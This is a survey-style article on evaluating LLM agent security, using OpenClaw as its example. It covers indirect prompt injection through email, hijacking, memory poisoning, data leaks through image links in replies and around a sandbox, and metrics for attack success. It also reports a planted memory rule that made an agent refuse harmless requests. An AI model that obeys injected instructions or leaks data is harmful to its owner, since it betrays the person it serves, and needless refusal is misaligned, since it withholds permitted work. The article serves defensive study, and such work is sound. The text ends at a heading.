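# Security evaluation of LLM agents, from input to local execution

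## How an LLM agent works and where an attacker can reach it

In an LLM agent, a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and other software carries them out, in a loop, until a user's task is complete. An agent reads mail, opens web pages, edits files and runs commands, whereas a chatbot only produces text and a person decides what to do with it. An attacker who can influence the output of an agent's model may therefore be able to delete a folder or steal a password. Evaluators of agent security try to find out how often such attacks succeed and by which route.

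The backbone model is the language model that makes the agent's decisions. The harness is the ordinary software around it, which assembles the model's context (all the text and other data it receives for one inference step), carries out the model's tool calls, and returns the results. The model works from this context alone. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that the model has no access to the user's history, or even to information about its own capabilities, unless the harness includes it. The agent's work has five stages: input handling, model inference, tool calls, external resources and execution. These stages cover a request from start to finish, though formal threat models sometimes divide the work differently.

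Many of the security studies of 2026 test the same agent, OpenClaw, an open-source program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025 under another name. The user talks to it through WhatsApp, Telegram or a similar app, and it runs on a "laptop, homelab, or VPS" (a rented virtual server), according to its launch announcement. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that routes messages, a runtime that plans steps and calls tools, a memory, and a backbone model that the user can swap for another company's. OpenClaw's open code, direct access to its owner's files and popularity (more than 330,000 GitHub stars by the same paper's count) make it an obvious choice for testing.

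### One request through the five stages

Suppose a user has such an assistant on a laptop and asks it to summarise their new email and file the attachments. The harness runs on the laptop, and the backbone model runs in a company's data centre.

At the input handling stage, the harness receives the message and builds the first context. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the harness adds its own base instructions, the text of certain workspace files, and material from the agent's skills. A skill is an installable package of instructions, and often code, that gives an agent a new ability. The harness also controls whose messages are processed, since a stranger who could message the assistant could try giving it orders. OpenClaw's *Security* says that, by default, the gateway on a regular computer accepts connections only from that computer, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender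 with a pairing code instead of processing the message. These defaults don't cover skills, so the author of an installed skill may have text in the context before the user types anything.

Next, in model inference, the agent sends the context to the model provider. The backbone model decides whether to return a text reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular tool with particular parameters. In this example, it requests the unread messages. An attacker can do little on this first pass unless a malicious skill or an old note is already in the context.

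The tool call is still only text when the harness intercepts it and determines whether it runs. OpenClaw checks the arguments against the tool's schema, a formal list of the permitted fields and types, and lets plugins block a call before it runs. The schema check catches malformed calls but not harmful ones that are well formed, because a call that forwards a message to an outside address looks the same whether or not the owner wanted to forward it. The attacker may also have supplied the tool. Many agents connect to external tools and data through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) lists people who publish plugins with a hidden second function among the likely adversaries.

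When the mail server responds, the request reaches the external resources stage. Subject lines, message bodies and attachment text enter the context, and anyone who knows the user's address can write them. The harness decides how to present this text (OpenClaw wraps outside text in markers that label it as untrusted), but it can hardly leave it out when the user has asked for a summary. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* states that emails and attachments can carry adversarial instructions even if only the owner can message the agent. The loop then returns to model inference with the email text in the context.

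On this second pass the model requests folders for the invoices and the photographs, and the harness creates them. This step is local execution, because it changes files on the user's own machine. The operating system's permissions determine what is possible here, along with those of a sandbox if the user has turned one on. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to limit what executed code can reach. OpenClaw makes it optional, and with the sandbox off, commands run directly on the machine that hosts the gateway. The attacker controls the contents of every attachment that the agent saves. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies flaws in the unpacking of archives as one way past a sandbox's limits. If a stranger's email has already changed which tool calls the model requests, the attacker also influences the commands.

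A trust boundary is any point where data or control passes between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. Dehghantanha singles out the boundaries where outside content enters the context and where the model's output reaches the software that executes it. Dehghantanha argues that, at the second boundary, engineers should treat the model as an "untrusted code generator" and validate all its output.

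### What the agent keeps and what it sends back

After filing the attachments, the agent may also save a note for next time, for example that invoices from a certain supplier go into a certain folder. Such notes are part of its persistent state, the memory, settings and files that an agent keeps from one session to the next. The harness loads these notes into later contexts, so the agent's output in one session becomes input in another. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes that the model writes for itself into every session.

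An email that gets one false sentence into the notes an agent keeps between sessions can affect later sessions without being sent again. Deng and colleagues showed this in OpenClaw by planting an invented rule in the agent's memory, after which the agent refused harmless requests in later sessions. A test that starts every case with an empty memory would miss this effect.

The reply can leak data too. SC Media reported that a researcher got a chatbot to put an invisible image in its answer, and the image sent the user's chat data to a third party. This kind of attack works when the chat window displays the answer, without running a command on the user's machine. Carelessness can also leak data without any attacker. OpenClaw's verbose mode can print tool arguments, web addresses and data from the model's context, which is harmless in a private chat but can expose that data to others in a public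 channel. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the return of results as a stage with its own risks.

### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

An email that carries instructions for the agent is an example of prompt injection. The *prompt injection* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, defines this as an attack that exploits the way untrusted input is combined with a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types malicious text into the agent's input. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content the agent will read, such as an email or web page. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that in the indirect case the user can be a victim who unknowingly brings a third party's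 text into the prompt.

A model can follow instructions that arrive in an email because the email and the user's request reach it in the same form, as parts of one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The harness adds role tags to mark which parts are system instructions, user messages or tool output, and developers train models to give some roles more authority than others. But the tags are also input, so they only shift the probabilities of what the model produces next, and nothing enforces them.

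Older software had the same problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database engine can never treat the input as an instruction. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this fix does not carry over to LLMs because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, and natural language does not. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C says that there is no data or instruction inside the model, "only ever 'next token'".

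In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) give some direct evidence of how a model internally represents the role a text belongs to. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to the reasoning that gpt-oss-20b produced before answering in a short conversation about gardening. Under the correct tags, the probe gave this text an 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning. The figure was 83% with every tag removed and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as the user's words. The result therefore depended on writing style, and the tags had almost no effect.

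That is one conversation in one model, though the researchers found the same pattern in others. They also ran 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data. The success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in one shared space with no enforced separation. The proof does not rule out perfect prevention in a different architecture. It also does not give a failure rate, and users would care a great deal whether a model follows one injected instruction in ten or one in a hundred thousand. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering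 practice but not a hard security boundary. Their usefulness is usually measured by attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's defined goal, alongside utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes.

David C concludes that designers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone with fewer privileges can persuade to use its own. The practical advice is to restrict what the model can do. David C relays a rule from a discussion between two developers that a model processing a party's text should have only that party's privileges. The rule is simple, but it would stop the assistant on the laptop from doing its job, because a stranger has no right to create folders on the user's disk. Under this rule, the agent could summarise the stranger's email but could not file the attachment.

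### Misuse and hijacking

Whether an injection is direct or indirect depends on its route, not on who is attacking whom. In misuse, the user turns the agent to harmful ends, as when the owner of the laptop tells the assistant to probe a neighbour's network. In hijacking, a third party takes over an agent that is working for somebody else, as when a stranger's email makes it forward the owner's tax return. Ye and colleagues map their own version of this distinction, between chat jailbreaks and agent hijacking, onto direct and indirect injection. Most cases fit this mapping. One exception is a stranger who addresses the agent in a group chat, injecting text directly even though the victim is the agent's owner.

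Evaluations often cover only one of the two, which affects how their results should be read. Wang and colleagues built 205 test cases for OpenClaw and five products derived from it, covering 13 kinds of attacker behaviour from reconnaissance to data theft. The tests are framed largely as high-risk instructions to the agent, so a successful attack shows that the agent will do something harmful when told to, but not how often an email could make it do the same. Refusal works on requests that are harmful on their face, but a hijacker's request often looks harmful only to someone who knows where it came from. An agent that refused all 205 instructions might still forward the tax return, since forwarding a document is ordinary work when the owner asks for it.

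The relevant test results depend on who uses the agent. OpenClaw's security guidance is written for gateways with one trusted operator each, and it disclaims any protection between hostile users who share a gateway. For a personal assistant set up this way, hijacking is the main worry. A company that gives its whole staff access to one agent needs results for both hijacking and attacks by users.

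### Three questions inside "hosted or local"

Describing an agent as hosted or local conflates where the model runs, where the harness runs, and where actions take effect. The terms usually refer to the harness. In a local deployment, it runs on hardware the user controls, even if the model runs elsewhere, and in a hosted deployment, it runs on a provider's servers. The assistant in the email example is a local deployment with a remote model, and its actions take effect on the laptop's disk and in the user's mail account.

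If the user also moves the model onto the laptop, the text of the mail no longer goes to a model provider, which improves privacy. But the stranger's email still reaches the model, and the agent still changes files on the same disk. Running the model locally may even increase one risk, because some self-hosted model servers treat certain character strings in ordinary text as the structural markers that separate roles. An email containing those strings could forge a role boundary. OpenClaw strips them from outside content for this reason, while OpenAI and Anthropic filter requests on their own side.

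Moving the harness changes where commands run. MaxClaw, a version of OpenClaw from the Chinese company MiniMax, runs entirely in the cloud, so its commands don't execute on the user's laptop. However, a cloud agent that holds the user's mail credentials can still send mail in the user's name. Moonshot AI's KimiClaw is harder to classify because it can either create an instance in the cloud or connect its web page to an OpenClaw installation the user already has. In the second case, the agent looks hosted in the browser but runs commands on the user's own machine. A rented virtual server is also hard to classify, because the user administers the harness but a provider owns the hardware.

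A "local" product and a "hosted" one may therefore differ in where the model and harness run and where actions are executed, and often in which backbone model they use. If their attack success rates differ, the comparison alone cannot show which of these differences is responsible.

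## Threat models that divide an agent into stages

A threat model describes who might attack a system, which parts they can reach and what they could damage. Researchers can write one from the system's design without running any attack. People mostly test the attacks they have thought of, so a component missing from the threat model is usually missing from the experiments too.

### Adversaries, trusted components and paths

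Dehghantanha and Sajad Homayoun describe five classes of adversary. An external attacker has no special access and talks to the agent as any user could. A malicious content provider may never talk to the agent but controls something it will read, like the stranger who emails the assistant on the laptop. A supply-chain attacker tampers with a component the agent depends on, such as a plugin or a set of model weights. An insider has direct access to prompts, secrets or settings, though the paper mostly covers insiders' honest mistakes. The fifth adversary has taken over an outside service that the agent trusts, such as a mail account. Because this adversary's instructions arrive through a legitimate account, being more suspicious of unknown senders doesn't help.

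The same paper puts four things in the trusted computing base (TCB), the set of components whose compromise undermines the security of the whole system. These are the model's weights and system prompt, the software that runs tools and enforces isolation, the store of secrets and credentials, and the index of private documents. User messages, web pages and tool outputs are outside the TCB.

A threat model can trust the weights and still treat the model as an untrusted code generator. An attacker who could rewrite the weights would control every decision, but one who can't may still get a harmful tool call out of genuine weights. Deng and colleagues also include the weights in their trusted computing base (TCB), so they don't analyze poisoned weights. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) instead treats the model as a potential attacker of the TCB, which must withstand anything the model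 does, much as an operating system's kernel must withstand any request from a hostile program. On that view, an evaluator can assume that the model always obeys the attacker and check whether the surrounding software still prevents the damage.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use a causal threat graph to trace how one compromise leads to another. Its nodes are stages of the pipeline or states of the system, and an arrow between two nodes means that the first can influence the second. Each arrow is labelled with the attacker's technique and any precondition. For the laptop assistant, one path would run from the stranger's email to the model's context, then to a tool call that forwards a document, and then to the tax return leaving the machine. The analyst then marks the arrows that a defence could block.

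The paper describes five common attack paths through its graph. Two start with instructions, typed directly or hidden in content, and end in a misused tool. In the third, the attacker uses one tool to set up an attack through another, and each step can look harmless by itself. The fourth begins with a poisoned document index and may have no effect until someone asks a question that triggers it. The fifth passes from one agent to another. The graph has no cycles, so to include a poisoned note that returns in a later session, an analyst has to draw that session as a separate set of nodes. One of the paper's proposed metrics is the length of the shortest path from an untrusted input to a privileged action.

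### A formal definition of a secure action

Whether forwarding a tax return is an attack depends on who asked for it. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, turn this observation into a definition. At each step t, the model f chooses an action:

aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ )

Here p is the user's prompt, Trₜ₋₁ is the trajectory (the earlier actions and their results), and Mₜ is the agent's memory. The tilde means the model samples the action from a probability distribution, so identical inputs can lead to different actions.

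An input is any separate piece of information in the context, for instance the prompt, one tool result or one saved note. Every input has one or more sources, such as a user, a file or a website. The set Sₐᵤₜₕ contains the sources that the system has authenticated at that moment. A graph G = (S, R) records permissions, where S is the set of all sources and the pair (s, s′) is in R if s may access or influence s′. With the state of the outside systems, Eₜ, these make up the execution context:

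Cₜ = (p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ, Eₜ, Sₐᵤₜₕ, G)

Judging an action also requires knowing its provenance. The function I picks out the inputs that acted as instructions for the action, and L traces each input to its sources. The function Hₚ extracts the user's objective, o₀, from the prompt. Hₜᵣ returns 1 if the trajectory so far serves that objective and 0 if it doesn't, and Hₐ does the same for a single action. Siu and colleagues call all five functions oracles because they specify what a perfect checker would have to know, whether or not anyone can build one.

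An action is secure in its context if it meets four conditions. O is the set of objectives the agent may pursue at all.

| Property | Condition | A breach by the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | o₀ ∈ O, and Hₜᵣ(Trₜ₋₁, o₀) = 1 | Asked to sort the mail, it drifts into buying office supplies |
| Action alignment | Hₐ(aₜ, Trₜ₋₁, o₀) = 1 | While sorting the mail, it opens the owner's medical records |
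| Source authorization | Every source of every instruction it followed is in Sₐᵤₜₕ, or Hₐ = 1 | It forwards a tax return because a stranger's email told it to |
| Data isolation | (s, s′) ∈ R for every source s of the data it sends and every destination s′ | It quotes one client's prices in a reply to another |

These conditions define familiar attacks more exactly. A jailbreak is a request whose objective lies outside O. An indirect prompt injection occurs when the agent follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. If a user asks the agent to follow a recipe from a website, the oven temperature is an instruction from an unauthenticated source, but following it serves the user's objective, so this is not an injection. A filter that flags every instruction in outside text would wrongly flag it.

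However, source authorization can never fail by itself under this formula, because the second condition already requires Hₐ = 1, which is enough to satisfy the third. In one of the paper's examples, a recipe page tells a shopping agent which stored payment method to use. The paper classifies this as a violation even though the purchase serves the user's objective, but the formula would allow it. Possible repairs include a stricter Hₐ that also accounts for who should choose the payment method, or a list of decisions that outside sources may never make.

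Siu and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and found that each documented attack broke at least one of the four properties, but they do not claim that the list is complete. They cover a single agent acting for a single user and leave out attacks on availability. The function I is the hardest to approximate because nobody can yet reliably trace a model's action to the text that caused it. Their framework is more immediately useful for designing tests. They point out that current benchmarks do not state which sources are authenticated or which data flows the owner permits, so an evaluator can't tell whether an action was a breach.

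### Where authors cut the pipeline

The formal framework has time steps but no stages, so it doesn't show an engineer where to put a control. Papers that do use stages divide the pipeline in different places. Deng and colleagues use five lifecycle stages: initialization, input, inference, decision and execution. Wang and colleagues, in their tests of OpenClaw and its variants, use seven, although their abstract condenses these to four. *ToolMinimize* (2026) presents software that removes unnecessary personal data from tool calls. The paper treats writing a call's arguments and running the tool as separate stages because the software has to act between them.

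The table sets these divisions against the five stages of the email example, with two extra rows for matters that are not stages there.

| Part of the agent's work | Deng and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | *ToolMinimize* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input handling | Initialization; input | Input ingestion; authentication and routing; extension ecosystem | User input |
| Model inference | Inference; decision | Planning and reasoning | LLM reasoning; argument construction |
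| Tool calls | Decision; execution | Tool execution | Between argument construction and tool execution |
| External resources | Input | Input ingestion | No separate stage |
| Execution | Execution | Tool execution | Tool execution |
| Saved memory | Inference | State update | No separate stage |
| Reply to the user | No separate stage | Result return | No separate stage |
| Easy to see | Attacks planted before the first message | Faults in login and routing, bad memory writes, leaks in replies | Private data that a call does not need |
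| Easy to miss | Leaks through the displayed answer | Whether the harness or the operating system should have stopped a command | Hostile text in a tool's result |

Memory runs through all five stages of the email example, so a test organised strictly by those stages could skip it. A coarser division avoids this gap but can group together inputs that need very different treatment. *AgentKernel* (2026) has only perception, cognition and execution, with the question of identity cutting across all three. Almost any agent fits that scheme, but "perception" covers both the owner's message and a stranger's web page. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists seven boundaries instead of stages, including the passage from saved memory to a new session and from a plugin registry to the developer who installs from it.

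Stage labels can also be less precise than they look. Wang and colleagues assign each of their 13 attack categories to one or more stages and then calculate a success rate per stage. Reconnaissance, for example, counts under both input ingestion and planning. The seven stage totals therefore add up to 371 cases, in a benchmark of only 205. One successful attack can raise the rate at two or three stages, so a high rate for a stage doesn't show that the failure happened there. To locate the failure, an evaluator would have to follow individual runs and record which check failed to stop the attack.

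Any division built around the model's reasoning may also understate ordinary software faults. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) sorted 470 security advisories, filed between the end of January and mid-April 2026, by the interface at fault. The gateway's connections accounted for 121 and the adapters for messaging platforms for 119, together just over half. Only 11 concerned the agent's context window. Someone who tested only the model's responses would therefore have missed most of the known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw. Prompt injection could still be a major problem, because advisories normally report faults that a programmer can patch, which excludes a model's tendency to obey instructions in an email.

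The same paper adds a second axis, the attacker's progress from initial access to final impact. It adapts five of the axis's six steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of intrusion tactics, and adds a new one called context manipulation, in which the attacker changes the information the model relies on without running any code. The second axis helps analyze attacks that cross several components. In one case, vulnerabilities from three advisories of moderate or high severity formed a complete route to running code on the host.

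*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds timing to the analysis by sorting attacks into four classes. An attack may take effect within one model call, later in the same session, or in a future session through memory. The fourth class covers attacks that are not bounded by sessions, such as slow drift in the agent with no single malicious input, or a trigger hidden in the model's weights that may stay inactive indefinitely. A poisoned note in memory belongs to the third class. It is hard to catch because the write and the later read both look normal, and no single session contains evidence of both.

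Chu also divides the agent into seven layers and offers a proof that a defence confined to one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. This is a reasonable warning against relying on one filter, but the proof is limited because it assumes that a payload introduced in one layer causes no observable change in the others. A successful attack usually does cause such a change. If a poisoned note in memory makes the agent email a stranger, a control on the mail tool can block the message without reading the memory.

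### One developer's OpenClaw installation

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to a single hypothetical deployment. A solo developer runs an online booking platform and uses OpenClaw on a workstation. The developer sends the agent instructions through Telegram, and the agent also reads and answers customers' support emails. It can run shell commands and query the production database, which holds customer records, bookings and invoices. The sandbox is off, as it is by default.

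The analysis starts with seven assets the developer could lose: API credentials, messaging accounts, workspace files, memory, the agent itself, the database and the platform's end users. It derives nine harmful outcomes from these and rates the impact of eight as High. Because the impact ratings vary so little, the ranking of risks depends mostly on likelihood.

They then select four threat sources with a plausible motive and a way in: a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accident. For each outcome they draw an attack tree, a diagram that breaks the outcome into objectives the attacker must achieve, techniques for achieving them, and specific routes through this installation. For example, a customer who wants other customers' records has two objectives, to redirect the agent and to get the data out.

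Each route receives a likelihood of Low, Moderate or High. For a deliberate attack, this combines how well the attacker's skill matches what the route demands with how likely the route is to work given the existing controls. The attacker will choose the easiest route to each objective but needs every objective, so the likelihood of the outcome is

likelihood = min over objectives ( max over routes )

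A matrix combines this with impact to give a risk score from 1 to 9. The authors work through three outcomes in detail.

| Outcome and threat source | Controls | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records leaked (malicious customer) | None | High | High | 9 |
| | Sandbox without network access | High | High | 9 |
| | Sandbox, recipient allow-list and output sanitising | Low | High | 3 |
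| Booking platform overloaded (competitor) | None | High | High | 9 |
| | Limits on database queries | Low | High | 3 |
| Booking records corrupted (accident) | None | Moderate | High | 6 |
| | Read-only database role | Low | High | 3 |

The sandbox does not change the first score. It prevents shell commands from sending data over the network, but OpenClaw's message tool runs on the gateway, outside the sandbox, and can still send an email. The agent can also leak customer data through the web address of an image in its Telegram reply. The formula uses the easiest remaining route, so closing one of several leaves the score unchanged. The score falls only when the developer also restricts who may receive email and cleans web addresses in the agent's replies. The rating for redirecting the agent remains High throughout, because the agent's job is to read customers' emails.

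The low score for the allow-list may be optimistic. The attacker in this scenario is a customer, and the agent has to reply to customers, so a list that includes all customers would let it send the stolen records to the attacker. Excluding customers from the list would prevent the agent from providing support. The developer would need a narrower rule, perhaps one that lets the agent send each customer only that customer's own data. This is close to the data isolation property in the formal framework.

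The third outcome can occur without an attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel old unpaid bookings, and the model writes a database command that cancels the paid ones as well. A read-only role prevents this, but it also prevents the agent from cancelling the unpaid bookings. Having a person approve each change, another control that Van hamme and colleagues list, would let the agent do the task but take up the developer's time. The starting score is 6 because they give each outcome the highest impact rating from any threat source, and a deliberate attack on the booking records rates High. In their matrix, they rate accidental corruption only Moderate, which would have given a score of 4.

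### Coverage without frequencies

A threat model can reveal weaknesses without an experiment. In the MATRA case, the analysts found from the architecture alone that a sandbox, the obvious control, leaves two ways out for customer data, and a designer can act on that without an attack success rate. Similarly, Deng and colleagues list 15 threats against five layers of defence, and for ten of the threats only one layer offers any protection. This fits poorly with their own argument for overlapping defences, and a designer can use it to see where a single failure would be enough for an attack to succeed.

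The same method can reveal gaps in the research. Chu sorted 116 papers by layer and by time class and found no benchmark for attacks that span sessions or lie dormant in a model's weights. Because one person did the sorting and the search largely left out industry reports, the exact counts are uncertain. But Ling, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure LLM Agents*, similarly concluded from 247 papers that benchmarks underrepresent risks that build up over long tasks or depend on saved state.

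None of these analyses can show how often an attack works. Van hamme and colleagues rate injection by email as High because no control in the installation applies to it. The rating would be the same whether the backbone model followed the instructions in one malicious email in fifty or in nearly all of them. The scores only rank the risks, so a fall from 9 to 3 does not mean a third as many leaks. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on expert judgement, and experts can differ. They give a poisoned memory the lowest impact of their nine outcomes, while Chu places long-term memory corruption among the most severe threats.

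They suggest using data from attack tests to calibrate the likelihoods, and the attack tree shows which data to collect. For the leaked customer records, a tester would measure the share of malicious emails that redirect the agent, and then the share of those runs in which data leaves the machine. If the figures were 10% and 50%, 5% of malicious emails would succeed. An input filter would lower the first figure and an allow-list would lower the second, so a developer who saw only the final 5% would not know which of the two to improve.

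## What to measure at each stage

The two-step calculation for the leaked customer records works for any number of steps. In a hypothetical test, 100 emails, each containing an injection, arrive at the laptop assistant. A filter on incoming text lets 40 through. The model proposes the attacker's tool call for 20 of those, the harness permits 10 of the calls, and 4 achieve what the attacker wanted.

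| Step | Attacks arriving | Attacks getting through | Conditional rate | Share of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter lets the email in | 100 | 40 | 40% | 40% |
| Model proposes the attacker's call | 40 | 20 | 50% | 20% |
| Harness permits the call | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10% |
| Call achieves the attacker's goal | 10 | 4 | 40% | 4% |

A conditional rate counts only the attacks that reached that step. Multiplying the four conditional rates gives the end-to-end rate:

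0.40 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.04

An evaluator could truthfully report this agent's ASR as 50%, 20% or 4%, depending on what is measured. The model follows 50% of the injections it sees, 20% of all the emails lead to a malicious proposal, and 4% of all the emails cause the damage.

Multiplying the rates gives the exact end-to-end rate for these 100 emails, but not necessarily the rate after a developer changes one step. Suppose a stricter filter lets in only 20 emails instead of 40. If the 20 additional emails it blocks are crude ones the model would have ignored, the model's conditional rate rises from 50% to 100% and the end-to-end rate stays at 4%. The developer therefore has to rerun the whole test after each change.

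Attack success rates (ASR) for web agents can differ widely between steps. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) explains two rates from WASP, a benchmark for browsing agents. Intermediate ASR counts runs in which the agent turns to the injected task at any point, and end-to-end ASR counts runs in which it finishes that task. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), conventional agents had intermediate rates of up to 52.8% and end-to-end rates of up to 5.6%. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts any diversion as a successful attack, out of caution, and reports 36.1% to 61.1% for a basic agent on WASP's simulated Reddit site. Those figures are not comparable with the 5.6% end-to-end rate, which counts only runs that finish the injected task.

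A low end-to-end attack success rate can also mean that the model is too weak to carry out the attack. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that the small model Gemma3-4B resisted more attacks than Qwen3-4B but also completed fewer ordinary tasks. They suspect that it resisted partly because it cannot follow complex instructions. If so, a more capable replacement might complete attacks that Gemma3-4B could not.

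The invented test also doesn't measure how often an attack reaches the assistant, because it delivers every email. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) points out that tests of indirect injection usually assume the attacker's text is already in the agent's context. An attacker who plants a web page can't be sure the agent will open it. If the agent opened one planted page in ten and the later rates stayed the same, 0.4% of planted pages would succeed.

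### Metrics and formulas

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose seven metrics for agents and also define an eighth, patch half-life. They give formulas but no measurements. The table lists all eight beside the metrics that researchers already use in experiments.

| Stage | Metric | Formula | Used in experiments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input handling | Detection rate (recall) | Injected inputs flagged ÷ all injected inputs | Yes |
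| Input handling | False-alarm rate | Harmless inputs flagged ÷ all harmless inputs | Yes |
| Model inference | ASR per attempt | Attempts in which the model does what the injection asks ÷ all attempts | Yes |
| Tool calls | Unauthorised-call rate (hijack rate) | Runs in which the agent calls the attacker's chosen tool ÷ all runs | Yes |
| Tool calls | Policy Adherence Rate (PAR) | Executed actions that comply with policy ÷ all executed actions | Proposed only |
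| Tool calls | Out-of-Role Action Rate (OORAR) | Actions outside the agent's permitted role ÷ all executed actions | Proposed only |
| External resources | Retrieval Risk Score (RRS) | Σ αᵢ r(dᵢ), with Σ αᵢ = 1 | Proposed only |
| Execution: privilege gained | Privilege-Escalation Distance (PED) | Fewest steps from any untrusted input to any privileged action | Proposed only |
| Execution: data lost | ASR for data theft | Runs in which protected data reaches the attacker ÷ all attempts to steal it | Yes |
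| Execution: containment | Time-to-Contain (TTC) | Time of containment − time the incident began | Proposed only |
| Execution: money lost | Cost-Exploit Susceptibility (CES) | E[ Σ c(aₜ) ] over steps t = 1 to T | Proposed only |
| Whole agent | End-to-end ASR | Attempts that achieve the attacker's final goal ÷ all attempts | Yes |
| Whole agent | Unsafe Action Rate (UAR) | Scenarios with a policy violation ÷ all scenarios | Proposed only |
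| Whole agent | Utility | Legitimate tasks completed ÷ legitimate tasks attempted | Yes |
| After a flaw becomes public | Patch half-life | Time until half of the vulnerable installations are fixed | Proposed only |

The false-alarm rate needs its own test on harmless emails, because a test on 100 injected emails doesn't measure it. The rarer attacks are, the more this rate matters. Suppose the filter above, which catches 60% of injections, also flags 2% of harmless emails, and one email in a thousand contains an injection. Out of 100,000 emails, it would catch 60 injections and flag about 2,000 harmless messages. Its precision, the share of flagged emails that really are attacks, would be about 3%. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports a recall of 99.53% and a precision of 100% for a filter that rewrites tool results. Recall could be similar for an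 inbox with the same kinds of attack, but precision would stay that high only if false alarms remained extremely rare across a much larger volume of harmless mail.

At the tool stage, results depend heavily on the choice of denominator. Suppose each of the 100 runs in the invented test contained ten executed actions, and the attacker's ten permitted calls were the only violations. PAR would be 990 out of 1,000, or 99%, while UAR would be 10% and end-to-end ASR 4%. Adding 100 harmless scenarios without violations would halve UAR to 5%, because its definition allows harmless scenarios in the test set. A UAR therefore means little unless the proportion of attack scenarios is reported with it.

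OORAR has a different weakness in that it misses harmful actions that fall within the assistant's role. An assistant that forwarded its owner's tax return to a stranger could still score a perfect zero, because forwarding documents is part of its role. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) uses a hijack rate, the share of all runs in which the injection causes the agent to call the tool the attacker chose. This measure would count the forwarded tax return, but the evaluator has to know the attacker's goal. That is easy in an experiment and usually impossible from the logs of a working agent. OORAR can still be calculated from those logs.

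For outside content, RRS gives each retrieved document dᵢ a risk r(dᵢ), based on features such as its origin and whether it contains commands, and a weight αᵢ for how much the agent relies on it. The score is the weighted average of the risks. If an internal note has risk 0.1 and weight 0.5, a supplier's page has risk 0.2 and weight 0.3, and an unknown web page has risk 0.9 and weight 0.2, the score is 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.29. The unknown page alone could carry the injection even though this score seems moderate, so an evaluator worried about injection should probably report the highest single risk as well as the average.

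PED is calculated from the threat graph, so it describes the design and doesn't change from run to run. Dehghantanha and Homayoun interpret a higher value as meaning more barriers to escalation, but by default each step counts as one unit, guarded or not. A path with four unguarded steps therefore scores better than a path with two guarded ones. To measure the privilege an attacker gains, an evaluator would have to count the runs that end with access the attacker didn't have at the start.

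To measure TTC, the evaluator runs a drill, starting a harmless incident such as an endless loop and timing how long the automatic cut-off or a human operator takes to stop it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend reporting the slow cases as well as the median. A short TTC limits a runaway loop or a gradual leak but does little about a single email that leaves in a second. CES applies when the attacker wants to run up the owner's bill. In its formula, c(aₜ) is the price of the action at step t, and E is the average over the agent's random behaviour.

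### Security and utility together

A low attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show that an agent is still useful, because an agent that does nothing has an ASR of zero. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a standard injection detector on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks to which they added data-theft attacks. The detector cut ASR from 56% to 0%, but benign utility, the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, fell from 52% to 7%. They therefore report ASR together with benign utility and utility under attack.

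The second term has no settled meaning. *Heads of Security* (2026) averages task completion over all combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task. *Learning to Inject* (2026) gives a combination a score of 1 if any successful attack also leaves the user's task complete, or if every attack fails and the agent completes the user's task. By that definition, a high score can be a bad result, because the agent's owner may never notice an attack if the agent also completes the owner's task.

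A token limit can affect measures of both usefulness and security. *Heads of Security* ends any run that exceeds 12,288 tokens and counts both the user's task and the attacker's as failed. This is a reasonable way to control cost, but a verbose agent will look less useful and more secure than it would with a higher limit.

### Repeated attempts

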